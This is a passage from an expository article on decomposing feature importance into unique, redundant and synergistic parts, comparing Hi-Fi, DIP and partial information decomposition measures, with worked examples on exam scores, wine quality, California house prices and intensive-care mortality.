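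The greedy search can still miss synergy entirely. Van Santen and colleagues give the example of a target that records whether an odd number of three independent on–off inputs are on. Each input is useless until both of the others are present, so adding a single partner changes nothing and the search stops at once. It finds no synergy, although all the information is synergistic. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) applies the same three-part formula to an already trained model, which avoids refitting.

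### Scores for individual observations

Explained variance is an average over a dataset, so a feature with a high score can still make some predictions worse. In *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns*, Ontivero-Ortega, Fania and colleagues (2025) calculate the three parts for each observation. They subtract the squared error of the prediction with the feature from the squared error without it, using the same sets of partners as for the whole dataset. Averaging the results over all observations gives the original scores.

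Individual scores can be negative. In the first exam example, a student who did the homework but not ten hours of study earns 4 points. Without any features, the best prediction is 4, which is correct. Knowing about the homework raises the prediction to 7, which increases the squared error from 0 to 9, so homework has a standalone score of −9 for this student. For a student who did both and earned 8 points, the squared error falls from 16 to 1, a score of +15. Three quarters of students have a score of +15 and one quarter have a score of −9, so the average is 9, the explained variance.

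The researchers applied the method to mortality from Alzheimer's disease in Italy's 107 provinces from 2015 to 2019, using 32 features that included pollution, income and other illnesses. Deaths from circulatory disease were the best single predictor of this mortality, but mostly duplicated information in other features. Ozone, fine particles (PM10) and nitrogen dioxide were the most synergistic features. Ozone's synergy was strongest in the provinces of Bergamo and Brescia, where its unique contribution was very low. A single Shapley-based score ranked circulatory deaths first and ozone second, but did not show how differently they contribute.

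The paper suggests that the synergy may reflect complementary biological effects of the pollutants, and that urban green space may change the effects of pollution. The analysis gives little support to the second idea because it used linear regression, in which a given rise in ozone has the same effect however much green space a province has. Any synergy in this analysis must come from correlations among the features, as in the suppression example, so it is not evidence that one feature changes the effect of another. The dataset is also small for 32 features, with 535 observations that are repeated measurements of the same provinces.

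### Dependence on the regression model

In theory $v(S)$ refers to the best possible predictor, but in practice an analyst has to choose a type of regression, and the results hold only for that type. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues state this limit in both papers. In the seven-feature problem, a linear regression would show no contribution from $d_1$ or $d_2$, because it can't represent their product.

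A restricted model can also hide redundancy. Let $x_1$ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, let $x_2 = x_1^2$, and let the target equal $x_2$. A linear regression on $x_1$ explains none of the target's variance, so the contribution of $x_2$ appears to be entirely unique. A model that can square its inputs predicts the target perfectly from either feature, so the two are completely redundant.

The wine data may contain a case of this. König and colleagues found citric acidity highly redundant using a flexible model built from decision trees, but it was not among the most redundant features in Hi-Fi's analysis with linear regression, which were density, chlorides and volatile acidity. The two methods differ in other ways, but a curved relation between citric acidity and quality would explain the discrepancy.

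Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several types of model. They did so for the particle data, where linear regression and the model with squares and products gave similar results. *Information-theoretic quantification of high-order feature effects in classification problems* (Lazic, Bara and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information to extend Hi-Fi to classification, where squared error is a less natural measure. The analyst then doesn't need to choose a regression model, but must still choose how to estimate the information from a finite sample.

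## Separating interaction from dependence

Positive net cooperation can come from an interaction or from suppression. Negative net cooperation doesn't rule out an interaction, since redundancy between the features may outweigh it. To tell these cases apart, we need to split net cooperation into a part due to interaction and a part due to dependence. The part due to dependence is always zero when the features are independent.

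### Independent features

For independent features, the main effects $f_1$ and $f_2$ and the interaction $f_{12}$ in the functional ANOVA are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to that of the function:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = V_1 + V_2 + V_{12}.$$

Dividing each variance by the total gives the Sobol indices. Engineers use them to study computer simulations, whose inputs they can draw independently. For $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, all three indices are 1/3.

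Let $f$ be the best predictor of a target. Given only $x_1$, both $f_2$ and $f_{12}$ average to zero, so $v(\{1\}) = V_1$. Likewise, $v(\{2\}) = V_2$, while both features together give $v(\{1,2\}) = V_1 + V_2 + V_{12}$. Net cooperation therefore equals $V_{12}$. Since a variance can't be negative, independent features never show net redundancy, and any net synergy between them is interaction. Van Santen and colleagues similarly prove that redundancy in the mutual-information version of Hi-Fi is zero whenever the two features are independent.

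*iLOCO (2025)* builds a test for interactions on the functional ANOVA. It adds the LOCO scores of two features and subtracts the increase in loss from removing both at once. For two independent features and squared error, this is $(V_1 + V_{12}) + (V_2 + V_{12}) - (V_1 + V_2 + V_{12}) = V_{12}$. The same calculation gives net cooperation whether or not the features are independent, so it gives +0.75 for the exam with homework and a review session, even though those two features don't interact.

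### What dependence breaks

With conditional filling, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ had a joint effect when the features were correlated. Applied to correlated features, the functional ANOVA's formula for independent features also wrongly gives the sum an interaction, and the variances of the terms no longer add up to the variance of the sum. For normal features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the main effects are $1.5x_1$ and $1.5x_2$, and the supposed interaction is $-0.5(x_1 + x_2)$. Their variances of 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75 add up to 5.25, but the variance of the sum is only 3.

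*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for models that predict the time until an event. In one simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.9 and a third was independent of both. With conditional filling, the method produced interaction effects involving all three, which the paper attributes to conditioning on correlated features. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the functional ANOVA that differ in how they treat the feature distribution.

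One approach, used by Du and colleagues, is to map correlated features to independent coordinates, score the coordinates, and then transfer the scores back to the features. If two features have a correlation of 0.8, each receives 80% of its own coordinate's score and 20% of the other's. The method is meant to keep scores from shrinking when features are correlated, as LOCO scores did at this correlation in their simulations with 2,000 observations.

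This works for scoring features, but it can't separate interaction from dependence, because whether a function is additive depends on the coordinates. The function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has no interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$. If their correlation is 0.8, rewriting the function in the independent coordinates $z_1$ and $z_2$ gives $z_1^2 + z_2^2 + 1.6z_1z_2$, and the product term accounts for 39% of the variance.

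### The best additive model and what it misses

König and colleagues keep the original features. Their method is called DIP, for disentangling interactions and dependencies. It starts from the best predictor of the target, $f = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1, X_2]$, and finds the additive model $g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$ that comes closest to it in squared error. Whatever the additive model misses is the pure interaction:

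$$h = f - g_1 - g_2.$$

If any part of $h$ were predictable from $x_1$ alone, adding that part to $g_1$ would improve the fit. The same is true of $x_2$ and $g_2$. So a pure interaction averages to zero at every value of $x_1$ and at every value of $x_2$:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid X_1] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid X_2] = 0.$$

$h$ is therefore uncorrelated with every function of a single feature. For independent features, $h$ equals $f_{12}$. For the sum $x_1 + x_2$, which has no interaction, $h$ is zero at any correlation between the features.

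With dependent features, even a product of two centred features is not a pure interaction. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are positively correlated, a large $x_1$ usually comes with an $x_2$ of the same sign, so their product is usually large and positive. The same happens when $x_1$ is very negative. The square of $x_1$ therefore predicts part of the product, and so does the square of $x_2$. For normal features with variance 1 and correlation $\beta$, König and colleagues' formulas simplify to

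$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = \frac{(1 - \beta^2)^2}{1 + \beta^2}$$

when the function is $x_1x_2$. The product itself has a variance of $1 + \beta^2$. The pure interaction is thus 36% of the product's variance at a correlation of 0.5, and 1.1% at 0.9. A small pure interaction between strongly correlated features means that the data rarely distinguish a product from a sum of curves. It is not evidence that the underlying formula is additive.

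### Splitting net cooperation

With these three functions, net cooperation takes a few lines to derive. The pure interaction is uncorrelated with both main effects, so together the features explain

$$v(\{1,2\}) = \mathrm{Var}(g_1) + \mathrm{Var}(g_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1, g_2) + \mathrm{Var}(h).$$

For someone who knows only $x_1$, the best prediction is $g_1 + \mathbb{E}[g_2 \mid X_1]$, because $h$ averages to zero. The covariance of these two terms equals $\mathrm{Cov}(g_1, g_2)$, since averaging $g_2$ at each value of $x_1$ doesn't change how it varies with a function of $x_1$. Hence

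$$v(\{1\}) = \mathrm{Var}(g_1) + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_2 \mid X_1]) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1, g_2),$$

and $v(\{2\})$ is the same with the features swapped. Subtracting both from $v(\{1,2\})$ leaves

$$\Psi_{12} = \mathrm{Var}(h) - \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_2 \mid X_1]) - \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_1 \mid X_2]) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1, g_2).$$

König and colleagues state their theorem in the same form, grouping the last three terms into a single dependence term that they subtract from $\mathrm{Var}(h)$.

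The interaction can only raise net cooperation. The next two terms, called cross-predictability, can only lower it, and they measure how much of each main effect could be predicted from the other feature. The covariance can have either sign. When it is positive, the two effects tend to push the target in the same direction, and each feature's apparent effect, measured alone, includes some of the other's. When it is negative, each feature's effect partly hides the other's until both are known. Suppression occurs when a negative covariance outweighs the cross-predictability.

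Three versions of the exam example cover these cases. The first pairs homework with ten hours of study, and the second pairs it with a review session, as described earlier. The third has the same students as the first, but either activity alone earns the full eight points, and everyone then loses one point.

| Exam | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Interaction | Cross-predictability | Twice the covariance | Net cooperation |
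|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework and study add up | 9 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 4 | −6 |
| Homework and review session | 2.25 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.25 | −2 | +0.75 |
| Either homework or study is enough | 9 | 9 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 4 | −3 |

The second exam has net synergy without any interaction, and the third has an interaction despite net redundancy. In the third, the best additive model still gives four points for each activity. The pure interaction is +3 for students who did exactly one activity and −1 for everyone else. It averages zero among students who did the homework, because a quarter of them did not study for ten hours, and it also averages zero in every other row and column. The interaction therefore adds its variance of 3 to what the features explain together but does not change what each explains separately.

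Correlated features can also have a dependence term of zero. König and colleagues give the example of two numbers from 0 to 99 that share their first digit but have independent last digits. The target is the sum of the last digits. The correlation between the two numbers is 0.99, but it comes entirely from the first digit, which does not affect the target. Each number explains half of the target's variance and neither can replace any of the other's contribution, so they are not redundant.

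The pure interaction and the total dependence term are always unique. The split of the dependence term into cross-predictability and covariance is unique only if $g_1$ and $g_2$ are also unique, apart from a constant. König and colleagues prove that they are if, for instance, the features take discrete values and every combination of values can occur. Exact copies fail this condition. Suppose $x_2 = x_1$ and the target is $x_1 + x_2^2$, as in the earlier example where the S-R-I split could give any redundancy from 0% to 100%. The dependence term is 3, the target's full variance, however the formula is written. With $g_1 = x_1$ and $g_2 = x_2^2$, all of it is cross-predictability, but if both terms are divided equally between the copies, half of it is covariance.

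### Equal explained variances, different cooperation

König and colleagues use their theorem to show that explained variances alone can't reveal whether features cooperate. Let

$$Y = x_1 + x_2 + c\,x_1x_2,$$

where the features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\beta$. In the first version, $c$ and $\beta$ are both zero. The target's variance is 2, and each feature alone explains 1, or half.

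In the second version, $c = \sqrt{6}$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The two linear terms contribute a variance of 3 and the product contributes 6 × 1.25 = 7.5, for a total of 10.5. Given $x_1$, the expected value of $x_2$ is $0.5x_1$, so the best prediction from $x_1$ alone is $1.5x_1 + 0.5\sqrt{6}\,x_1^2$. The square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 has a variance of 2 and is uncorrelated with the variable itself, so the prediction's variance is 2.25 + 1.5 × 2 = 5.25, again exactly half of the total. By symmetry, $x_2$ alone also explains 5.25, so net cooperation is zero, as in the first version.

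The DIP parts are very different. In the second version, the pure interaction is

$$h = \sqrt{6}\,\big(x_1x_2 - 0.4x_1^2 - 0.4x_2^2 + 0.3\big),$$

and the main effects are $x_1 + 0.4\sqrt{6}\,x_1^2$ and the same function of $x_2$, apart from constants.

| Part | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Pure interaction | +2.70 | +25.7% |
| Cross-predictability | −0.74 | −7.0% |
| Twice the covariance | −1.96 | −18.7% |
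| Net cooperation | 0 | 0% |

The interaction adds 2.7 units of variance, and dependence removes the same amount. In both versions, the share of variance explained is 0% with no features, 50% with either feature alone and 100% with both. Shapley values, LOCO and Hi-Fi are also identical, because with squared error they are all calculated from these shares.

The explained variances and the feature correlation together don't determine how much of the prediction depends on an interaction. The features are correlated in only one of the two versions, but König and colleagues also give three targets that all use normal features with a correlation of 0.5. In each, $x_1$ explains 70% of the variance, $x_2$ explains 30% and the two together explain all of it. Applying their formulas to the three targets gives pure interactions of 0%, 10% and 27% of the variance, each offset by a dependence term of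 about the same size.

DIP can tell these targets apart because it uses one more piece of information, the accuracy of the best additive model. In practice, this means fitting a full model, an additive model and one model for each feature alone, then comparing their errors on held-out data. The full model's advantage over the additive one estimates $\mathrm{Var}(h)$, and subtracting net cooperation from that gives the dependence term. (The algorithm in the paper's appendix subtracts in the opposite order, so its result has the opposite sign to the term in the theorem.)

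The additive model must be flexible enough to fit any curve, or the curvature it misses will be counted as interaction. In the cancellation example, a linear regression would give an interaction of 7.5 instead of 2.7. König and colleagues use explainable boosting machines, which build a separate curve for each feature from many small decision trees and can add interactions where the analyst allows them.

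### House prices

The method also works for two groups of features, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ can each include interactions within their own group. When one group is a single feature and the other is all the remaining features, the single feature's LOCO score equals what it explains alone, plus the interaction, minus the dependence term.

König and colleagues did this for 20,433 Californian districts, predicting median house prices in 1990 from longitude, latitude and ocean proximity. Each coordinate explained little alone, and its LOCO score came mostly from interaction, because only the two together identify a place. Ocean proximity was useful alone, but longitude and latitude could replace it, since a district's location determines how far it is from the sea. Because this redundancy is with the pair of coordinates, comparing ocean proximity with either coordinate alone could miss much of it.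 The PyPI page for the *DIP Decomposition Package (dipd)* includes code that repeats this three-feature analysis.

When the researchers used all the features in the dataset, income, like ocean proximity, scored low despite being a useful predictor, because it shared its contribution with other features. They found similar results for the coordinates and ocean proximity when they decomposed SAGE values, which average a feature's gain in explained variance over many orders of adding the features. This suggests that the results are not specific to LOCO.

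Work on the housing data shows why the interaction needs to be pure. Lengerich and colleagues found that an unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude placed California's most expensive real estate in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed the error and showed that it came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model (2025)* compares an additive model of the prices with one that also has pairwise terms. Adding these terms made the interaction between latitude and longitude important and their main effects less important. A pure interaction can't take variance from the main effects, because it is uncorrelated with them. The shift may mean that the model's interaction term included some additive effects, but it could also occur because the importance scores are relative to the most important feature.

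### Wine quality

König and colleagues also report the correlations behind the suppression between residual sugar and density in the wine data. Quality has a correlation of −0.30 with density and −0.03 with sugar, and the two features have a correlation of 0.55 with each other. When the researchers divided the wines into six groups by density, the correlation between sugar and quality averaged 0.17 within the groups. Within groups of similar sugar content, the correlation between density and quality strengthened to −0.36.

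In a linear regression, the first three correlations are enough to calculate every term of the theorem. Density alone explains 9.0% of the variance in quality and sugar alone explains 0.1%, but together they explain 11.6%, so net cooperation is about +2.5 percentage points. The model is linear, so the interaction term is zero. Cross-predictability lowers net cooperation by 6.1 points, and the negative covariance raises it by 8.7.

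König and colleagues also found interactions with their more flexible models, and these played a larger role when they analysed sugar with one other feature than with all the others at once. They explain that an interaction in a two-feature model can stand in for features the model excludes. For example, if the target equals $x_3$, and $x_3$ is $x_1x_2$ plus noise, then $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact in a model that excludes $x_3$ and are useless in one that includes it. A pure interaction therefore describes how a given set of features predicts the target, and doesn't show that two features act jointly on it in the world. Van Santen and colleagues likewise argue that using information-theoretic measures of synergy to make claims about mechanism requires assumptions from outside the data distribution.

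### Redundancy and synergy inside the dependence term

Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues, who developed Hi-Fi, object that DIP's dependence term combines redundant and synergistic effects. Hi-Fi separates redundancy from synergy, but its synergy term includes both interaction and suppression. They also point out that Hi-Fi identifies which other features are responsible for these effects, and they regard the two methods as complementary.

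The objection is correct about the total. In the earlier regression example, where the features have correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 with the target, net cooperation is zero when the features' correlation with each other is 0.923. The best predictor is then $1.56x_1 - 1.04x_2$. Cross-predictability is 3.0 and twice the covariance is −3.0, so the dependence term is zero, as it would be for independent features. Reporting the two parts separately shows that they cancel. But they are not amounts of redundancy and synergy, because each is three times the target's variance in size. A positive covariance also counts towards redundancy, as in the first exam.

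Hi-Fi does no better on this pair. Each feature has only one possible partner, so Hi-Fi's redundancy and synergy are both zero as well. Its advantage appears with three or more features, when a feature is redundant with one partner and synergistic with another. In the wine data, Hi-Fi found that density was among the most redundant features and, together with residual sugar, the most synergistic. DIP's comparison of density with all the other features would merge these effects into one dependence term. König and colleagues can recover the partners only by analysing each pair separately, as they did for sugar and for citric acidity.

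In its developers' test problem, Hi-Fi finds synergy in two pairs of features but doesn't show that the synergy has different causes. The target includes the product $d_1d_2$ and a signal that $a_2$ and $a_3$ each measure imperfectly. Only $a_2$ and $a_3$ also have unique parts, but this doesn't identify the cause, because two features with main effects and an interaction would have them too. For $d_1$ and $d_2$, DIP would give an interaction of 1 and a dependence term of zero. For $a_2$ and $a_3$, it would give no interaction and a dependence term of −0.313, made up of a cross-predictability of 0.322 and a doubled covariance of −0.636. The difference may not matter to an analyst choosing which features to keep, since both pairs are worth keeping together. It matters to a doctor who wants to know whether a drug's effect depends on a patient's age, because suppression between the drug and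 age could produce the same synergy even if the drug worked equally well at every age.

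## Why the data do not fix a unique split

Neither Hi-Fi nor DIP can separate redundancy from synergy when a pair of features has both. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition (PID) to quantify each separately. PID treats the features as sources of information about a target and measures information instead of explained variance.

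### Four parts and three equations

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one or more features reduces uncertainty about the target. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the target is the AND of two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, then it is 1 a quarter of the time and has 0.811 bits of uncertainty. When one input is 0, the target must be 0, but when that input is 1, the target is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing one input therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so each input has 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of mutual information with the target. The two inputs together determine the target, so they carry all 0.811 bits.

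Write $I_1$ and $I_2$ for what each source says about the target alone, and $I_{12}$ for what both say together. PID divides $I_{12}$ into redundancy $R$, which either source provides, two unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$, which only one source provides, and synergy $S$, which only the combination provides. These parts must satisfy

$$I_1 = U_1 + R, \qquad I_2 = U_2 + R, \qquad I_{12} = U_1 + U_2 + R + S.$$

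The split has four unknowns but only three equations, so one unknown is free. For AND, setting redundancy to 0 makes each unique part 0.311 and synergy 0.189. Setting redundancy to 0.1 makes each unique part 0.211 and synergy 0.289. Setting it to 0.311 makes both unique parts 0 and synergy 0.5. More data would not help choose between these splits, because the calculations already use the exact probabilities.

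The equations do fix the difference between redundancy and synergy. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives the co-information:

$$C = I_1 + I_2 - I_{12} = R - S.$$

This is net cooperation with its sign reversed and information in place of variance. For AND it is −0.189 bits, a net synergy.

Williams and Beer supplied the missing number by defining a measure of redundancy, $I_{\min}$. For each value of the target, it takes the smaller of the two sources' amounts of information about that value, then averages these minimums over all values. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) points out that the rest of their framework sets the structure of the decomposition but doesn't determine the sizes of the parts.

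The split depends on how redundancy is measured. In an example from Williams and Beer, a target takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often. One source reveals whether it is 2, and the other reveals whether it is 1. With the measure $I_{\min}$, redundancy is 0.585 bits, synergy is 0.333 bits and each source has a unique part of 0.333 bits. Williams and Beer describe the system as clearly synergistic, even though redundancy exceeds synergy. But a redundancy of 0.252 bits with no synergy is consistent with the same mutual information values.

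### The overlap

Van Santen and colleagues write every solution in terms of one number, the overlap $\delta$:

$$R = \max(C, 0) + \delta, \qquad S = \max(-C, 0) + \delta, \qquad U_i = I_i - \max(C, 0) - \delta.$$

Increasing the overlap $\delta$ by one bit lowers each unique part by one bit and raises both redundancy and synergy by one bit. The overlap can't be negative, because the smaller of redundancy and synergy would then be negative too. It also can't exceed the value of the smaller unique part at $\delta = 0$, because that part would then be negative. The nonnegative solutions therefore lie on a line segment.

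The information version of Hi-Fi lies at the end where $\delta = 0$. Minimum mutual information (MMI) lies at the other end. It sets redundancy to the smaller of $I_1$ and $I_2$, and so counts all the weaker source's information as shared with the stronger one.

For exclusive-or (XOR) with two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the segment shrinks to a point. Neither input alone carries information about the output, but together they provide one bit, so every nonnegative PID gives one bit of synergy and sets the other terms to zero. The segment also shrinks to a point whenever one source alone carries no information about the target, or none beyond what the other carries.

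The choice matters most in an example called RdnXor. Both sources contain the same random bit, and each also contains a private random bit. The target consists of the shared bit and the XOR of the two private bits, so the natural description is one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy. But $I_1$ and $I_2$ are each 1 bit and $I_{12}$ is 2 bits, so the co-information is zero, and Hi-Fi assigns one unique bit to each source and no redundancy or synergy.

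MMI gives the right split for RdnXor but not for COPY, in which the target lists two independent bits, one from each source. COPY has the same three mutual informations as RdnXor (1, 1 and 2 bits), so MMI again reports one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. The natural description of COPY is one unique bit per source, as Hi-Fi gives. $I_{\min}$ makes the same mistake as MMI because it compares how much information the sources provide without checking whether it is the same information. No rule that uses only the three mutual informations can be right about both RdnXor and COPY.

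### What each measure holds fixed

Other measures use more of the joint distribution. Van Santen and colleagues show that several of them have the same form. Each holds some properties of the data fixed and defines redundancy as the largest co-information among a set of distributions that share those properties, or as zero if none is positive. Fixing fewer properties allows more distributions into the set, so the redundancy stays the same or increases.

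BROJA, named after its inventors' initials, holds each source's relation to the target fixed and lets the relation between the sources vary. In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) justify this by arguing that a source has unique information only if someone who sees it can do better at some decision than someone who sees the other source. Whether such a decision exists depends only on how each source relates to the target.

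For AND, when the output is 0, each input is 0 two thirds of the time and 1 the other third. In the real distribution, the inputs are never both 1 in these cases. BROJA also allows a distribution in which they are always equal, both 0 two thirds of the time and both 1 the other third. Each input still relates to the output exactly as before, but the inputs are now copies, so all 0.311 bits are redundant, and BROJA assigns that redundancy to the real AND.

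The measure $I_{\text{dep}}$ is more restrictive. It keeps all three pairwise relations, including the one between the sources, but also uses a further distribution in which the sources are independent given the target. For AND, the pairwise relations fully determine the joint distribution, so only the further distribution matters. In that distribution, the inputs are equal two thirds of the time and share 0.082 bits of information, which is the redundancy under this measure.

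Van Santen and colleagues propose the pairwise-reference PID, a measure that does not use that further distribution. It writes the co-information as a pairwise part minus a triadic part. The pairwise part is the co-information of the least structured distribution with the same three pairwise relations. The triadic part measures the structure that appears only when all three variables are considered together. The overlap is above zero only when pairwise redundancy and triadic structure occur together. In RdnXor, each is one bit, and the measure separates them, whereas they cancel in Hi-Fi.

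The table gives redundancy, then synergy, in bits. In the last column, the target is a fair coin toss and each source is a copy of it with an independent 10% chance of error.

| Measure | What it keeps | AND | RdnXor | COPY | Noisy reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | The whole distribution | 0 / 0.189 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.320 / 0 |
| Pairwise reference | All three pairwise relations | 0 / 0.189 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.320 / 0 |
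| $I_{\text{dep}}$ | The same, plus one further distribution | 0.082 / 0.270 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.320 / 0 |
| BROJA | Each source's relation to the target | 0.311 / 0.500 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.531 / 0.211 |
| MMI | Only $I_1$ and $I_2$ | 0.311 / 0.500 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.531 / 0.211 |

BROJA and Hi-Fi split the information in the noisy reports differently. Each report alone carries 0.531 bits, and a second report adds 0.211. The two are equally reliable, so neither is more useful than the other for any decision. BROJA therefore assigns no unique information to either and counts the extra 0.211 bits as synergy. Hi-Fi counts 0.211 bits as unique to each report, since each adds that much to the other. Hi-Fi's split seems closer to what an analyst choosing features wants to know, but it means that two interchangeable sources both have unique information.

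The disagreement about AND is similar. The inputs are independent, which suggests that there is no redundancy, but when both are 0, either one alone determines the output, which suggests that there is some. Van Santen and colleagues consider both ends of the segment defensible here. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the existing measures and examines which desirable properties can hold together.

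### Claims that hold under every measure

Some statements need no choice of measure, provided all four parts are nonnegative:

- A pair with net synergy has at least that much synergy, and a pair with net redundancy has at least that much redundancy.
- If one source carries more information about the target than the other, its unique part is at least the difference between them.
- Hi-Fi's redundancy and synergy are lower bounds, and its unique parts are upper bounds.

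The AND function therefore contains between 0.189 and 0.5 bits of synergy. Whether it contains any redundancy depends on the measure. Whether the weaker source of a pair has unique information also depends on the measure, because MMI always sets that part to zero.

These guarantees fail for measures that allow negative parts, such as the one from the 2018 *Pointwise* paper. For AND, the position that Van Santen and colleagues calculate for this measure corresponds to about 0.56 bits of redundancy and a unique part of about −0.25 bits for each input.

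A positive value of $I_{12} - I_1 - I_2$ guarantees synergy, which is enough for some uses. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) ranks pairs of features by this score to find those that a classifier should consider together, and acknowledges that the score blends synergy with redundancy. A score of zero doesn't rule out synergy, as RdnXor shows.

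A positive synergy value from MMI is much weaker evidence. Van Santen and colleagues simulated 599 cases in which two binary features had additive effects on the log-odds of an outcome. MMI gave a positive synergy value in 86% of them, including 46% that had no net synergy. Across all the cases, 68% of MMI's synergy was overlap. BROJA's results should also be interpreted cautiously, because in 800 random distributions it gave positive values for both redundancy and synergy in at least 91% of each of the three groups tested.

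### Variance and information can disagree

The comparison of Hi-Fi's two versions showed that even the sign of the net balance can depend on the unit. Another example uses the same normal variables, with target correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 and a correlation of 0.1 between the features.

| | Explained variance | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone | 0.3600 | 0.3219 |
| $x_2$ alone | 0.1600 | 0.1258 |
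| Both | 0.4768 | 0.4672 |
| Both minus the sum of the two | −0.0432 | +0.0195 |

The pair is net redundant in variance (−0.043) and net synergistic in information (0.020 bits), although the data are the same.

The difference comes from the logarithm in mutual information. For normal variables, features that explain a share $v$ of the target's variance provide $-\tfrac12\log_2(1 - v)$ bits. Since adding logarithms multiplies what is inside them, a pair provides exactly the sum of its features' separate information when its unexplained share equals the product of theirs. Here $x_1$ leaves 64% of the variance unexplained and $x_2$ leaves 84%, so the product is 53.8%. If the pair explained exactly the sum of the features' separate shares of variance, 36% and 16%, it would leave 48% unexplained. It actually leaves 52.3%, so the pair explains less variance than the two features' sum but provides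 more information than their sum.

In general, if the features separately explain fractions $a$ and $b$ of the variance, net synergy in variance and net synergy in information have different signs whenever the two features together explain more than $a + b - ab$ but less than $a + b$. For normal variables, net synergy in variance therefore implies net synergy in information, but not the other way round.

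Stramaglia, Angelini and colleagues (2015), in *Synergetic and redundant information flow detected by unnormalized Granger causality*, study how well the past of several time series predicts another series. Like Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues, they prefer variance because the contributions of independent sources with additive effects then add up. If the two features above were uncorrelated, the pair would have no net cooperation in variance but 0.082 bits of net synergy in information. The information value would be correct, but it would mislead an analyst who takes synergy to mean an interaction.

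Stramaglia and colleagues also object to how PID treats normal variables. With a single target variable, BROJA, $I_{\min}$ and MMI coincide, and the redundancy equals the information that the weaker source provides about the target. In the example, it is 0.126 bits at every possible correlation between the features, including zero. At a correlation of 0.1, these three measures give 0.145 bits of synergy, while $I_{\text{dep}}$ gives 0.062 and Hi-Fi gives 0.020.

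The scale can determine whether there is an interaction at all. On the probability scale, AND has the interaction calculated earlier, with a variance of 1/16. But its triadic part is zero, because AND is the limiting case of a model in which the two inputs add on the log-odds scale. If random noise flips the output 10% of the time, the triadic part rises to 0.077 bits.

### Pairs that replicate in hospital data

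Despite these problems, a study can find relations that hold up in new data. Li, Bouma and Dhali (2026), in *When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?*, analysed records of 12,000 intensive-care patients from PhysioNet, a collection of medical data. The target was death in hospital. They classed each measurement as high or low, usually by splitting it at the median, and calculated the four parts with $I_{\min}$.

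To check for chance findings, they shuffled measurements among patients with the same outcome and repeated the calculation. In a random half of the patients, 51 of 351 pairs passed this check after a correction for the number of tests. They tested only those 51 on the other 6,000 patients, and 36 (71%) passed again. One of these pairs, level of consciousness and arterial oxygen pressure, had the strongest synergy in the full dataset, at 0.0127 bits. Urea nitrogen and creatinine, two blood measures of kidney function that they had chosen in advance, were redundant.

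The replication is good evidence that the pairs have a reproducible joint relation to the outcome, but it doesn't support $I_{\min}$ over other measures. Shuffling within outcomes doesn't change each measurement's relation to the outcome, which is all that $I_{\min}$'s redundancy depends on, so only the information from the pair together can change. The same is true for BROJA and MMI, so they would rank the real data against the shuffled data in the same way, although their synergy values could differ. The shuffled data can also contain synergy, as the noisy reports do under $I_{\min}$, so a pair can have significantly more synergy than the shuffled data and still be net redundant.

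In an artificial dataset from the same study, two features had purely additive effects on the log-odds of the outcome and together provided 0.0976 bits of information about it. $I_{\min}$ split this total into 0.0505 bits of synergy and 0.0471 bits of redundancy. The net synergy (synergy minus redundancy) was 0.0034 bits, so more than 90% of the reported synergy came from the choice of measure.

Li and colleagues wanted to use synergy to decide which measurement to take next for each patient. With five measurements per patient, their method was on average 2.6 percentage points more accurate than eight alternatives on the PhysioNet data. But the advantage remained when they stopped the method from proposing pairs, so they do not attribute it to synergy between pairs.

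### What to report

For a single pair, Van Santen and colleagues recommend reporting the co-information, its pairwise and triadic parts, and the largest possible overlap. A reader can use these to calculate Hi-Fi's parts and the range that every other nonnegative measure must fall in. Reports of BROJA or MMI results should also include the largest overlap. For normal variables the triadic part is zero, so the co-information and the largest overlap are enough.

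The wording of a claim should match the evidence for it. "Net synergy" describes negative co-information. "Triadic synergy" requires a statistically significant triadic part, which a standard likelihood-ratio test can establish. A claim about mechanism needs assumptions from outside the data, such as the absence of hidden common causes.

Estimated co-information is biased towards synergy, so small samples need a further check. If all three variables have $L$ levels and there are $N$ observations, the bias is about $(L-1)^3/(2N \ln 2)$ bits. With two levels and 6,000 patients, the bias is 0.0001 bits, negligible next to 0.0127. With five levels and 500 observations, it is 0.09 bits, enough to make a weakly redundant pair look synergistic.

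### The convention inside the S-R-I split

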